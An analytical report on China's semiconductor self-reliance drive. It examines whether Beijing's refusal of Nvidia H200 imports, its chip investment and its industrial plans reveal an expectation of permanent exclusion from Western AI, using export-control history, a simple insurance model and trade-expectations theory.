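# China's semiconductor self-reliance and the expectation of permanent exclusion from Western AI

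## Chips, export controls and the question of future access

China's semiconductor self-reliance drive is the state's effort to design, make and use computer chips without foreign suppliers. AI has made it urgent because companies train and run AI models on very large numbers of advanced processors, and American companies, above all Nvidia, design the best ones. Since 2022 the United States has used export controls (government rules that forbid certain exports or require a licence for them) to limit which processors China can buy. In December 2025 Washington agreed to let China buy the H200, a strong Nvidia chip though not the newest. Yet in early November 2026 about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*.

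Keeping out the H200 hurts Chinese internet companies, which want the chip and cannot yet get an equivalent from Chinese chipmakers. Trivium China's *Beijing to pursue AI self-reliance at all costs* (2026), a note from a firm that follows Chinese policy, called the decision a huge mistake that protects chipmakers at the expense of the AI companies who are their only customers. Trivium estimated that Chinese AI labs earn roughly a hundredth of their American rivals' revenue, and said a shortage of computing power was limiting their growth.

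One explanation is that the Chinese leadership expects permanent exclusion from leading Western chips and AI, and is arranging its industry to do without them. Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026) puts the case most strongly, arguing that Chinese regulators no longer see American chip companies as reliable partners and that there will be "no going back" to the old interdependence. Its main evidence is Washington's changing policy on the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip that it permitted, barred in April 2025 and permitted again in July. Similarly, *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles* (Ma, 2026), a report in the state newspaper *Global Times*, cites industry observers who call the move to domestic chips irreversible whether Washington tightens or relaxes its controls. That report is weak evidence of what officials privately expect, because a state newspaper would have reason to print the claim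 either way.

The Brookings argument concerns unreliable supply more than permanent exclusion. Access that a supplier can later withdraw gives a government much the same reason to build at home as permanent exclusion does. But a government that expects permanent exclusion will not wait for an offer of access, while one that merely distrusts the terms might accept an offer that nobody could withdraw. "Western AI" also includes finished models and computing power that Chinese firms rent in other countries, but most of the evidence about Beijing's intentions concerns only chips.

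China's pursuit of chip self-reliance and its expectation of permanent exclusion matter to anyone who hopes that the United States will reach advanced AI first and share it afterwards. Part of that plan's appeal is that a rival promised a share has less reason to race, but the promise can only influence a rival who believes it and has not already paid for a substitute.

Much of the same conduct also fits other explanations. Beijing may want a domestic supply in case it loses access to Western chips, which it would still like to buy and may well continue to get in some quantity. Ding Xuexiang, China's executive vice premier, told a conference in April 2026 that independent innovation would give Chinese AI the confidence to "withstand any containment or suppression", in Trivium's translation. His statement is equally consistent with expecting exclusion and with preparing for it as a possibility.

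Beijing may also want a chip industry for its own sake. In December 2025 David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, said China was turning down the H200 because it wanted "semiconductor independence" and meant to prop up Huawei, the country's leading designer of AI chips (Eastland, 2025, *China rejecting Nvidia's H200 chips, pushing for self-reliance*). Brookings describes a precedent from the early 2000s, when Chinese authorities kept Visa and MasterCard out of domestic card payments. Merchants put up with a worse network while China UnionPay, the domestic operator, grew into an equal of the foreign brands. Nobody was threatening to cut China off from card payments at the time, so fear of exclusion does not explain that case.

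Beijing's refusal may instead be a bargaining move. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025), which argues for strict controls, judged Beijing's earlier rejection of the H20 "almost certainly a negotiating tactic". Its reasoning was that China is so short of computing power that any American chip would help, and that the only other explanation was that Beijing did not understand how few chips its own factories could make. But Washington had approved the far stronger H200 a week before the paper appeared, and eleven months after that approval Beijing was still keeping most H200s out. This suggests it was not just holding out for a better chip than the H20, though it could be holding out for something more, such as Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, which remains under American controls.

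### What AI accelerators do

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. A model is a very large set of numbers called weights, and training and running it consist mainly of multiplying and adding long rows of numbers. An accelerator does thousands of these calculations at once, while an ordinary processor does a few at a time. The H200 is one example, and Huawei's Ascend series is the best-known Chinese line.

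Training builds a model from data. The system makes a prediction, measures the error, adjusts its weights slightly, and repeats this across a very large amount of text or images. Thousands of chips share the work and must constantly exchange results, so one slow chip or connection delays the others. Inference runs the finished model for users. Each request uses only a small group of chips, and an operator can spread requests over many separate machines, so weaker chips are adequate if there are enough of them and enough electricity.

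The Korea Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*, an agency report from November 2026, describes Chinese companies running models on chips from Huawei and other domestic suppliers while preferring Nvidia's for training. This division is weakening. Alibaba's chief executive has said the company is training the next generation of its Qwen models on its own chips, and DeepSeek, another leading Chinese developer, is reportedly training its next flagship model on Huawei's.

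The computing power a country gets from its chip factories is the performance of each chip multiplied by the number of chips. The Council on Foreign Relations uses this total as its main measure, and reports that the computing power used for a leading training run has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018. A country can partly make up for weaker chips by making more of them. DeepSeek's researchers found that Huawei's Ascend 910C performed about 60 percent as well as Nvidia's H100, a close relative of the H200. At that rate, matching three H100s takes five Ascend 910Cs, not counting the added difficulty of linking more chips together. This strategy requires making chips in very large numbers, and manufacturing is where China is weakest.

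### From design to finished chip

Engineers first design a chip in software, laying out billions of tiny switches called transistors and the wiring between them. Several Chinese companies do this, including Huawei, Cambricon and MetaX, but sources disagree somewhat about how well. In *China's chip push gains momentum*, published by the state newspaper Global Times, Liu Gang, an economist at a Chinese institute for AI strategy, said that China had made significant progress in high-end design but still lagged in advanced manufacturing. *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, from Perry World House, a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, counts both design and manufacturing as weak points. Liu's admission about manufacturing carries some weight because Global Times usually reports good news about Chinese industry.

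The design then goes to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips designed by others. The leading foundry is TSMC in Taiwan, and the main one in China is SMIC. The hardest part of a foundry's work is lithography, which uses light to print the circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer. Kwang and Lee's *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?* explains two lithography methods. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines can use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, and the "immersion" version adds a thin layer of water under the lens to sharpen the focus. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nanometres, which draws much finer patterns in fewer steps. Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines, and export restrictions keep them out of China.

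SMIC gets round this with multiple patterning, which prints one layer in several passes of the older light to produce finer lines than a single pass could. The method works better than many people expected. *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A* (Shilov, 2026) reports that SMIC's latest process packs transistors about as densely as TSMC's N6, an improved version of 7-nanometre technology. (Names like "7-nanometre" are now generation labels rather than measurements.) The resulting chips are still slower and less efficient than those made with modern processes. Nvidia last made an accelerator at the 7-nanometre level in 2020. *China can make advanced chips without EUV, but the bill keeps growing* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes how further progress by this route becomes more expensive, with larger chips, longer production times and a higher share of failures. China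 has reportedly begun mass production of its own immersion DUV machines, which would reduce its dependence on foreign toolmakers without giving it EUV.

An accelerator also needs memory that can supply data fast enough. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) does this with memory chips stacked beside the processor. The leading supplier is SK Hynix of South Korea. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) cites a Reuters report that CXMT, China's largest memory maker, planned in late October 2026 to begin limited production of an advanced type of HBM within two months. According to the report, only 20 to 30 percent of CXMT's chips met specifications, against about 70 percent at SK Hynix. At 25 percent, a factory has to make four chips for each one it can sell, compared with fewer than one and a half at 70 percent. In testing, CXMT's product performed more like SK Hynix's previous generation.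 *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese company was producing HBM in volume as of 25 November, and that Huawei ships memory under its own name without saying who makes it.

In packaging, the last step, a factory mounts the processor and memory stacks on a common base and connects them with very fine wiring. Tom's Hardware, a technology news site, lists limited advanced packaging capacity, the lack of EUV and the shortage of HBM as the constraints on Huawei's chips. Because a finished accelerator needs all these parts, progress at the foundry helps little if memory is short. Popa notes that Huawei, Cambricon and two other Chinese designers raised their AI chip prices by 20 to 50 percent in September 2026 as memory became more expensive.

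### American controls from 2018 to 2024

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Department of Commerce, writes and enforces these rules. One of its main tools is the Entity List, which names foreign companies that exporters may not send American goods to without a licence. Another is the foreign direct product rule, which extends American law to goods that foreign factories make with American technology. This rule applies widely in the chip industry because foundries everywhere rely on some American equipment.

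- April 2018: the department cut off ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, from all trade in goods under American export rules. ZTE had already accepted a penalty of $1.19 billion for illegal shipments to Iran and North Korea. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Secretary Ross Announces Activation of ZTE Denial Order* (2018), it had then lied about disciplining the staff involved.
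- July 2018: the department lifted the ban after ZTE paid a further $1 billion and placed $400 million in escrow, as the law firm Thompson Hine (2018) recorded.
- May 2019: Huawei went onto the Entity List.
- May 2020: Huawei had kept designing its own chips and ordering them from foreign foundries. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Addresses Huawei's Efforts to Undermine Entity List* announced that foundries using certain American equipment would now need a licence to supply them.
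- August 2020: the department extended the restriction to foreign chips generally, whoever designed them, if American software or technology had gone into them. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Further Restricts Huawei Access to U.S. Technology* (2020) also added 38 Huawei affiliates to the list.
- October 2022: the rules moved from single companies to the whole country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) covered high-performance chips, supercomputers and the tools for making advanced chips. Chinese-owned factories above set technical thresholds could expect a refusal, and Americans needed a licence to help them.
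- October 2023: Nvidia had been selling China chips that fell just under the 2022 limits. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) added a limit on performance density, roughly the computing power a chip packs into its area, and required licences for sales to Chinese companies' subsidiaries anywhere in the world.
- December 2024: the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) brought in controls on HBM and on 24 types of chipmaking equipment, and put 140 more entities on the list.

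ZTE paid to have its US export ban lifted within three months. No Chinese company could do the same under the 2022 rules, which applied to a buyer because of its location, regardless of its conduct. The controls also came to cover the tools for making chips as well as the chips themselves, and in 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security named impairing China's development of its own semiconductor industry as one of its two main objectives. An official in Beijing who read these documents in order could reasonably have concluded that Washington meant to stop China both from buying the best chips and from learning to make them. The documents are probably the best written evidence for an expectation of exclusion.

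Export controls cannot fully explain China's drive for self-reliance. In 2015, three years before the ZTE ban, China published Made in China 2025, its plan for moving into high-tech industries including semiconductors. *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, treats the controls as having accelerated an old policy. After 2024, American policy alternated between loosening and tightening. The most recent change, described in Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*, was a November 2026 rule on data centres abroad that serve Chinese customers.

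### The Chinese bodies that decide

On the Chinese side, several bodies under the State Council, China's cabinet, and the Communist Party share responsibility. The Ministry of Commerce runs foreign trade policy and China's own export controls, including those on rare earths, metals that many industries need. The National Development and Reform Commission drafts the five-year plans and has a say over large investment projects. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology makes policy for the electronics industry, including chipmakers, and for telecoms and software. The Cyberspace Administration of China regulates the internet and data security, which gives it grounds to object to foreign hardware as a security risk.

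The last three have all taken part in restraining purchases of Nvidia chips. In the summer of 2025 the Cyberspace Administration informally told ByteDance and Alibaba to pause new H20 orders and summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws, according to Patria.cz's *Čína zvažuje omezení přístupu k čipům Nvidie navzdory Trumpovu povolení*, a Czech report that draws on the *Financial Times*. That December, officials from the planning commission and the industry ministry called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent to ask how many H200s they would want and for what purpose, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. Officials do much of this through meetings and verbal guidance. They can reverse such guidance without publishing anything, and outsiders have to infer their motives from what they do. The commission and the ministry did not reply when reporters asked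 them in November 2026 about the chips waiting in Hong Kong.

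## When building at home reveals an expectation of exclusion

A government's conduct reveals a belief only if the conduct would make little sense without it. Most households buy fire insurance without expecting a fire, because the premium is small compared with the value of the house, but a household that moves its furniture into storage probably does expect one.

Smith (1988), in *East-West Trade, Embargoes, and Expectations*, applied this reasoning to the Soviet Union. Soviet trade figures for the 1970s seemed to show a deliberate effort to rely less on Western technology but no effort to hold down grain imports. Smith suggested that Soviet planners feared American pressure and thought themselves more exposed to it through technology than through grain. A general preference for self-sufficiency would not explain this contrast, because it would have affected both goods. But the contrast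 does not show which embargo the planners thought more likely. The United States did embargo grain after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, but grain is easy to buy from other countries, so the planners could have expected that embargo and still seen little need to prepare for it. Their conduct reflected the chance of a cut-off multiplied by the damage it would do, and so does China's spending on chips.

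### Four readings of China's conduct

China may be pursuing semiconductor self-reliance because it expects to be excluded, wants insurance against losing access, values self-reliance for its own sake, or wants leverage in bargaining. More than one of these motives may apply, and each suggests different behaviour from Beijing.

| Reading | Spending on home chips | Chips that Washington allows | Countermeasures, such as rare-earth controls |
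|---|---|---|---|
| Expected exclusion | Heavy across the whole supply chain, with little change when Washington relaxes its controls | Buys them before supply ends, or refuses them so that home producers get the orders | Retaliates or deters wider sanctions, without asking for chips |
| Insurance | Concentrated where dependence is greatest, rising after each cut-off | Buys and stockpiles, refusing only as much as home producers need to survive | Keeps them in reserve to make a cut-off less likely |
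| Self-reliance for its own sake | Starts before the controls and continues regardless of them | Refuses once home chips are adequate, even if they are worse | Uses them for other purposes |
| Bargaining | Well publicised, slowing once terms improve | Refuses openly, then accepts a better offer | Ties them to a demand and lifts them when Washington meets it |

Heavy spending fits the first three rows, so the large sums in Big Fund III, the latest phase of the state chip fund, do little to distinguish between them. The timing of the spending is a little more informative. China's 2015 industrial plan came before the controls, which supports self-reliance for its own sake. The later acceleration supports insurance or expected exclusion. *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) used language models to search earnings calls and analysts' reports,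 and found a similar acceleration among Chinese companies, which responded to American chip controls with more domestic research and development. Companies may tell investors what their government likes to hear, so this is better evidence of the direction of the change than of its size.

Refusing chips is a less direct sign of expected exclusion than it seems, since a government that expects to be cut off could just as sensibly buy everything it can before supply ends. Beijing has done some of each. In July 2026 it was reportedly about to allow limited purchases of the H200, which analysts described as a way to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" (Feng, 2026, *Game-changer?*). A government holding out for a better chip would have had little reason to accept part of an offer it had already turned down, so the episode is some evidence that the earlier refusal was not purely a bargaining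 tactic.

### The insurance model

A simple model shows how much fear of a cut-off it takes to justify a home industry. Let p be the chance that Beijing gives to a cut-off, and L the loss that China would suffer from one without a home industry. Let f be the share of that loss that a home industry would prevent, and C the cost of building it. Without the industry, China's expected loss is pL. With it, China pays C for certain and still expects to lose p(1 − f)L. Building is the cheaper course when C is less than pfL, that is, when

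p > C / (fL)

Suppose, for illustration, that C = 1, L = 10 and f = 0.5, in arbitrary units. The industry would save 5 units in a cut-off, so building is worthwhile whenever p, the probability of a cut-off, exceeds 0.2. A government that thought access had a 75 percent chance of continuing would expect to save 0.25 × 5 = 1.25 units for an outlay of 1, and would build. Heavy spending is therefore consistent with believing that access is almost 80 percent likely to continue.

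Nobody outside Beijing knows the real values, and the threshold depends on them. If AI became twice as important to the economy, L would be 20 and the threshold would fall to 0.1. Chinese spending could therefore rise steeply while Beijing's estimate of p stayed the same or fell.

Economists have used this kind of argument for decades. *Embargo Threat, Learning and Departure from Comparative Advantage*, a late-1970s paper by Arad and Hillman, describes a small country that can import a good today but may face an embargo later. Making the good at home costs more than importing it, but experience lowers the future cost. Arad and Hillman assumed that the country would never become the cheaper producer, which removes the usual argument for protecting young industries. The government in their model still produces at home if it thinks an embargo is likely enough. It expands production until the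 extra cost today equals the chance of an embargo times the saving that the extra experience would bring during one. Their example was Israel, which already made the Kfir fighter-bomber and was deciding whether to build its next warplane or rely on imports.

In Arad and Hillman's model, the price that a country expects to pay for imports if trade continues has no effect on how much it builds, because the home industry is useful only in an embargo. By that logic, a promise of cheaper American chips would not weaken China's case for building, but a lower chance of a cut-off would. Arad and Hillman also considered an embargo that becomes more likely as imports rise. Home production then has the second benefit of making the embargo less likely. Their government also dislikes risk, while the one in the simple model considers only average losses. A cautious government would accept a somewhat higher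 average cost to avoid the worst outcome, so it would build at a p below 0.2.

The threshold of 0.2 assumes that Beijing builds the whole industry or none of it, but Beijing can choose how much to build. Clayton and colleagues argue that the first part of an alternative supply is worth the most. In their account, a supplier with 95 percent of a market can dictate terms, but one with 85 percent has lost much of that power. Their main example is finance. Russia began building its own payment system and links to Chinese ones after the 2014 sanctions, and Clayton and colleagues think this helps explain why the much broader 2022 sanctions had a muted effect.

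The same pattern would change what spending shows about Beijing's beliefs. Suppose the first half of the outlay, 0.5 units, prevents 40 percent of the loss, or 4 units, and the second half prevents only another 10 percent, or 1 unit. The first half is worthwhile when p exceeds 0.5/4, or about 0.13, and the second only when p exceeds 0.5/1, or 0.5. A government with p at 0.25 would build a partial industry and stop. Continuing to full self-sufficiency would suggest either a much higher p or a wish for self-reliance in itself. According to The Decoder's *Despite Trump's approval, China slows Nvidia chip imports to protect domestic industry*, new chip factories in China must show that at least half of their equipment comes from Chinese suppliers, and the long-term goal is 100 percent.

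AI chips may not follow the pattern of finance, however. Training a leading model takes a very large number of accelerators, so a small domestic supply might prevent little of the loss from a cut-off. A partial industry would then be poor value, the choice would be closer to all or nothing, and even a very expensive programme would be consistent with a modest fear of exclusion.

### Refusing chips that are on offer

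Refusing foreign chips requires a stronger expectation of a cut-off than building chips at home does. Refusal immediately deprives AI companies of computing power, but it gives home producers more orders, and with them the experience to make later chips better and cheaper. Suppose refusal means a loss of 0.6 units now and raises f from 0.5 to 0.6. In a cut-off, the extra protection is worth 0.1 × 10 = 1 unit, so refusal is worthwhile only when p exceeds 0.6. If Beijing had no other reason to refuse, its refusal would show that it thought a cut-off more likely than not.

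Growth in the AI industry does not shift this threshold as it shifts the one for building. If AI became twice as important, a cut-off would do twice as much harm, but so would going without the chips today, so the threshold would stay at 0.6. Refusing the chips is therefore better evidence about p than spending is, provided that Beijing has no other motive.

China's January 2026 restrictions on Nvidia's H200 chips probably had several motives. BGR's *China Is Cracking Down On Nvidia Graphics Cards (For Good Reasons)* (2026) reported that experts variously attributed them to domestic chip production, security concerns and bargaining. The security concern is that the chips might contain hidden controls that someone abroad could use. The Decoder reported that officials saw American chips as a stopgap until Chinese manufacturers caught up, and were considering a quota that would make H200 buyers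 purchase a share of Chinese chips as well. After meeting Xi Jinping in Beijing in 2026, President Trump gave a similar explanation, that Beijing was holding back its companies' orders so that China could make such chips itself, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump says China is blocking Nvidia H200 purchases despite US approval*.

Suppose these other motives are worth 0.5 units to Beijing whether or not a cut-off ever comes. The net cost of refusal then falls from 0.6 to 0.1, and the threshold falls to 0.1. If the motives were worth 0.6 units or more, refusal would pay even if Beijing were certain of continued access. This figure includes only the value that protecting young firms has in normal times, such as future exports or jobs, because f already includes the protection those firms would provide in a cut-off. Outsiders have no good way to measure the separate motives, so they can't tell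 from a refusal alone whether Beijing is almost sure of exclusion or hardly fears it.

The option of stockpiling makes it harder to explain refusal purely as insurance. An H200 bought today would still run after a cut-off, so a government that feared losing supply would normally want its companies to stockpile them. Arad and Hillman left storage out of their model, partly because military equipment becomes obsolete. Accelerators become obsolete too, but they remain useful for some years. Beijing nevertheless wanted to keep companies from stockpiling H200s too early, according to The Decoder. If the refused chips would have prevented 5 percent of the loss, the net gain in f from refusing is only 0.05. Refusal would then be worthwhile only if p exceeded 0.6/(0.05 × 10), or 1.2, which is impossible for a probability, so on these numbers Beijing must have had some other motive.

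Beijing may also lose less by refusing American chips than it appears to. Chinese companies rent Nvidia chips in other countries and buy smuggled ones, which partly replaces the chips blocked at the border. An opinion article in the Taipei Times (2025) suggested that Beijing was pretending not to want American chips while it built "a bridge" to domestic ones. If the real loss from refusal were 0.3 units, the threshold without any other motive would be 0.3.

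### Interruption and permanent closure

In this model, p is the chance that Washington cuts off supply at some point, not the chance that it does so permanently. Suppose the chance of a cut-off is 10 percent each year. Over ten years, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. If each cut-off lasted a few months, Beijing could think an interruption likely and still expect to have access most of the time. A short cut-off would also do less damage than a permanent one, so L would be smaller and the threshold for building higher.

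Washington's reversals over the H20 chip give Beijing good reason to expect interruptions in supply, but weaker reason to expect permanent exclusion. A domestic chip industry protects against both, so building one does not show which one Beijing expects. Beijing's response to an offer that Washington could not withdraw would reveal far more, but so far Washington has offered only licences that it can revoke.

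A supplier's past behaviour probably affects p more than its current policy does. Smith argued in 1988 that an embargo works best for a country with a reputation for not using embargoes, because its customers will not have prepared. He thought the United States had ended up with "the worst of all possible worlds" by acquiring a reputation for embargoes that did not work. Clayton and colleagues similarly conclude that a dominant supplier can gain by credibly limiting its own use of coercion, since customers then see less reason to pay for alternatives.

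This is a problem for the view that selling chips to China will keep it from making its own. David Sacks, the White House adviser, has argued that dependence on American hardware could discourage Chinese competitors, BGR reported. But *Back to the Future*, an analysis by the research firm Rhodium Group of the decision to allow H20 sales, argued that keeping China "hooked" on American technology does not fit Beijing's plans. In the model, sales stop China from building only if they push p below the threshold, which on the illustrative numbers means Beijing must be more than 80 percent confident of continued supply. Sales that Washington justifies as a way to keep China dependent are unlikely to inspire that much confidence.

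### Copeland's trade expectations theory

Dale Copeland, a political scientist at the University of Virginia, argues in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015) that a great power acts on the trade it expects in future rather than the trade it has now. Under this "trade expectations theory", a state that expects trade to continue will let itself become dependent, because trade makes it richer and eventually stronger. But if it expects to lose trade, it foresees its own decline and may take more aggressive steps even while its present trade is high, as Copeland argues Germany did between 1900 and 1914.

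He measures dependence with an example in which trade raises a country's economy from 100 units to 110. If its partner then cuts off trade, the economy falls to 85, below where it started, because it has specialised and must now adjust. Its dependence is 25, the gap between 110 and 85. This gap is close to L in the insurance model, and a home industry reduces it because the economy falls less after a cutoff.

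Copeland (2022) gives Japan the longest treatment of any case in *When Trade Leads to War*. He writes that from 1880 to 1930 Japanese leaders accepted that becoming a great power required depending on foreign trade. In the 1930s they saw Britain, France and the United States retreat into closed trading blocs, and they tried to secure markets and raw materials by controlling their neighbours. This made Japan look more aggressive and gave Britain and the United States new reasons to restrict its imports. The United States imposed an oil embargo in 1941, and war followed.

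*Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11* (McAllister, Fordham and colleagues, 2016) collects three scholars' reviews of Copeland's book and his response. One reviewer, Patrick Shea, argued that if fear of losing trade drove Japan to war, it should have attacked before the embargo, while its oil supply was still in danger, rather than afterwards, when it had no trade left to lose. Shea also pointed out that a country can recover from a cut-off by rebuilding the industries it gave up, so its economy should climb back from 85 to 100.

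Copeland answered that expectations can change late and that governments try diplomacy first. Japanese trade was recovering in the 1920s, and nobody foresaw the collapse after 1929. In 1941 Japan tried three times to have the sanctions relaxed, and committed itself to war only in late November, once it was clear that President Roosevelt would not give way. A country that recovers to 100 has still fallen behind if its rivals have meanwhile grown to 120 or 130.

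His answer on timing is persuasive for Japan, though it makes the theory harder to test, since either an early or a late attack would now fit it. It also suggests that a Chinese government that still hopes for access will keep asking for it. On 17 November 2026, a day after Washington restricted Chinese companies' use of chips in other countries, Beijing condemned the rule as economic coercion and threatened countermeasures, according to EconoTimes' *China Seeks to Push Out Nvidia but Still Needs U.S. AI Chips*. Protesting is easy, but a government that had given up on Western computing power would have less reason to do it. Copeland relies on archives because he thinks leaders' expectations can't be measured accurately and their private papers are the best guide to them. Historians have such papers for Japan's leaders in 1941, but not for China's leaders today.

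Another reviewer, Benjamin Fordham, criticised Copeland for giving domestic politics too little weight. Trade benefits some groups more than others, and some may gain from reducing it. The objection also applies to the insurance model, which treats Beijing as a single decision-maker with a single estimate of p. EconoTimes, summarising a commentary from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, reports that Huawei wants American chips kept out so that Chinese companies buy its own. But Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek urgently want Nvidia's chips. Beijing has repeatedly blocked and then allowed imports since mid-2025. These reversals could reflect which companies had more influence at the time, even if the leadership's expectations of Washington stayed the same.

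Copeland applied his theory to China in August 2022, two months before the United States restricted chip sales to the whole country. He thought China's chances of catching up depended on Taiwanese chips, and that Beijing might invade Taiwan if it came to expect a cut-off. He advised Washington to promise continued supplies of chips, even while withholding the machines for making them. Washington then restricted both, and China responded by investing more in its own industry. Copeland had noted that an invasion could destroy the factories it was meant to secure. China could also hope to learn to make chips, whereas Japan could not have built any industry in time to replace American oil, so Japan's f was close to zero.

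## State plans and the Big Fund, 2014 to 2026

The Chinese government was funding a chip industry long before the United States restricted chip sales to China. The State Council issued support policies for chips and software in 2000 and 2011. McKinsey's *Semiconductors in China* (2014) reported that none of the government's several attempts to build a local industry had succeeded, and that China imported more than 90 percent of the chips it used.

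A larger effort began in June 2014 with national guidelines for the industry. The Chinese text, in the industry ministry (MIIT)'s *国家集成电路产业发展推进纲要*, lists three problems: chipmakers could not raise enough money, innovated little, and made products that did not match what the market wanted. It also cites industrial competitiveness and information security as reasons to worry about imported chips. China Daily's *China announces measures to boost IC industry* (2014) put chip imports at $232.2 billion for 2013, up 34.6 percent in a year, which made chips one of the country's four largest imports, along with oil, iron ore and LCD panels.

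The Wire China's *Big Fund* (2025) translates the guidelines' goals as mass-producing 28-nanometre chips by 2015 and 14-nanometre chips by 2020, and bringing the main parts of China's industry level with the most advanced in the world by 2030. The plan relied partly on foreign companies. The guidelines kept import duties off equipment that China could not make, and encouraged foreign chip companies to open research centres and factories in the country. This suggests that the government did not expect to lose access to foreign technology.

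Chinese officials already disliked depending on foreign technology. MIIT's *工业和信息化部关于加快推进工业强基的指导意见*, a February 2014 guidance paper on basic industrial capacity, stated that others controlled China's key technologies. Xi Jinping had gone further in March 2013, saying that "no one is willing to sell us technology" now that China was developed, and that core technologies "cannot be bought with money". The translation is by Strider, an American intelligence company. That summer, according to Chinascope, which translates and summarises Chinese sources, he called for great efforts in "areas where our necks can be choked".

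Xi was thinking particularly of defence technology, which Western governments had restricted for decades. Washington also blocked some civilian sales before the ZTE ban. In February 2015 the Commerce Department put four Chinese supercomputing institutions on the Entity List, which stopped Intel from supplying processors for Tianhe-2, then the world's fastest supercomputer. The drive therefore began before the chip controls that started in 2018, but after the United States had denied China some technology.

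### What the 40 and 70 percent targets covered

The State Council issued its ten-year industrial plan, *Made in China 2025*, in May 2015. The plan sets targets of 40 percent self-sufficiency by 2020 and 70 percent by 2025 for "core basic components and key basic materials" in manufacturing as a whole, including spacecraft, railways and household appliances. Commentators often misreport these as targets for chips. *China's Big Fund*, a page of coverage by the Taiwanese trade newspaper DIGITIMES, repeats the mistake, and the market research firm IC Insights measured China's progress against the 70 percent figure.

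The figures for chips come from a roadmap that an advisory committee under a vice premier published later in 2015. The roadmap, translated by the Georgetown University research centre CSET as *Roadmap of Major Technical Domains for Made in China 2025* (2020), projects that Chinese output would meet 41 percent of domestic demand in 2015, 49 percent in 2020 and 75 percent in 2030. *Made in China 2025* (Blaugher, Gordon and Dagher-Margosian, 2025), a staff study for a US congressional commission, acknowledges in a footnote that these were projections but goes on to treat them as goals.

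The starting figure of 41 percent is hard to reconcile with McKinsey's estimate that China imported more than 90 percent of its chips. The committee probably added up the sales of designers, foundries and packaging firms, which counts some chips more than once. In a paper for the US International Trade Commission, Kim and Verwey (2019) found that the roadmap's assumptions did not reflect how the industry works.

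IC Insights used a stricter measure, the value of chips made in China as a share of the Chinese market. That share rose from 10.2 percent in 2010 to 15.9 percent in 2020, according to EMSNow's *China Forecast to Fall Far Short of its "Made in China 2025"* (2021). Even this measure overstates the contribution of Chinese companies, because foreign firms own many of the factories. South China Morning Post's *China to fall short of Made in China 2025 localisation target* (2020) gives the 2019 share as 15.7 percent, of which companies headquartered in China supplied only 6.1 percentage points. Blaugher and colleagues put self-sufficiency at 16.6 percent in 2020 and expected about 30 percent by the end of 2025.

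Progress was much faster in older chips. Blaugher and colleagues found that Chinese firms' share of world capacity for chips at 28 nanometres and above rose from 19 percent in 2015 to 33 percent in 2023. In equipment for the 14-to-20-nanometre range, Chinese toolmakers met only 9.6 percent of domestic demand in 2023. This gap limits how much new factories add to self-reliance, because those that run on foreign machines replace a dependence on imported chips with one on imported tools. Rhodium Group's *Was MIC25 Successful* (2025) found that industrial upgrading had in some cases increased China's demand for highly specialised imports.

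### From Xi's 2018 speech to the 2026 electronics plan

On 28 May 2018, six weeks after the ZTE ban, Xi told a meeting of scientists that, in the usual English translation, key technologies cannot be asked for, bought or begged for. *Strive to Become the World’s Primary Center for Science* (Xi, 2021) has a more cautious translation, in which core technologies "may not be available when needed". Observers often treat the line as Beijing's answer to American pressure.

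Much of what Xi said repeated his earlier remarks. He said that China could fundamentally guarantee its economic and defence security only by holding core technologies in its own hands. He had used almost the same sentence in March 2013, as quoted in Nikkei Asia (2026). He also said that foreign control of key technologies "has not fundamentally changed". The ZTE ban gave him a vivid example of a danger he had been describing for five years.

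In a less quoted part of the speech, Xi said that China could "absolutely not go forward with closed doors" and should deepen scientific exchange with other countries. He made the same two points in *Speech at the Nationwide S&T Conference* (Xi 2024), a month after the state set up the third phase of its chip fund. Taken at face value, this suggests that China is pursuing self-reliance more as insurance than because it expects exclusion. But Chinese leaders praise cooperation in almost every speech of this kind, so the remarks are weak evidence of what Xi expects Washington to do.

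Later plans are more explicit about chips. In October 2025 the Party's recommendations for the 15th Five-Year Plan, which runs from 2026 to 2030, called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve decisive breakthroughs in chips and several other technologies. The Congressional Research Service's *Made in China 2025 and China's Industrial Policies* describes the 15th plan as part of the same continuum as Made in China 2025. In September 2026 the industry ministry and the planning commission issued a five-year plan for electronics manufacturing. Global Times reported that it has 17 tasks, and that "full-chain breakthroughs in integrated circuits" comes first among those for basic industrial strength. The plan covers design software, equipment and materials as well as chips, and it supports AI clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips. It aims to raise the whole sector's revenue to 30 trillion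 yuan ($4.5 trillion) in 2030, about 10 trillion yuan more than now.

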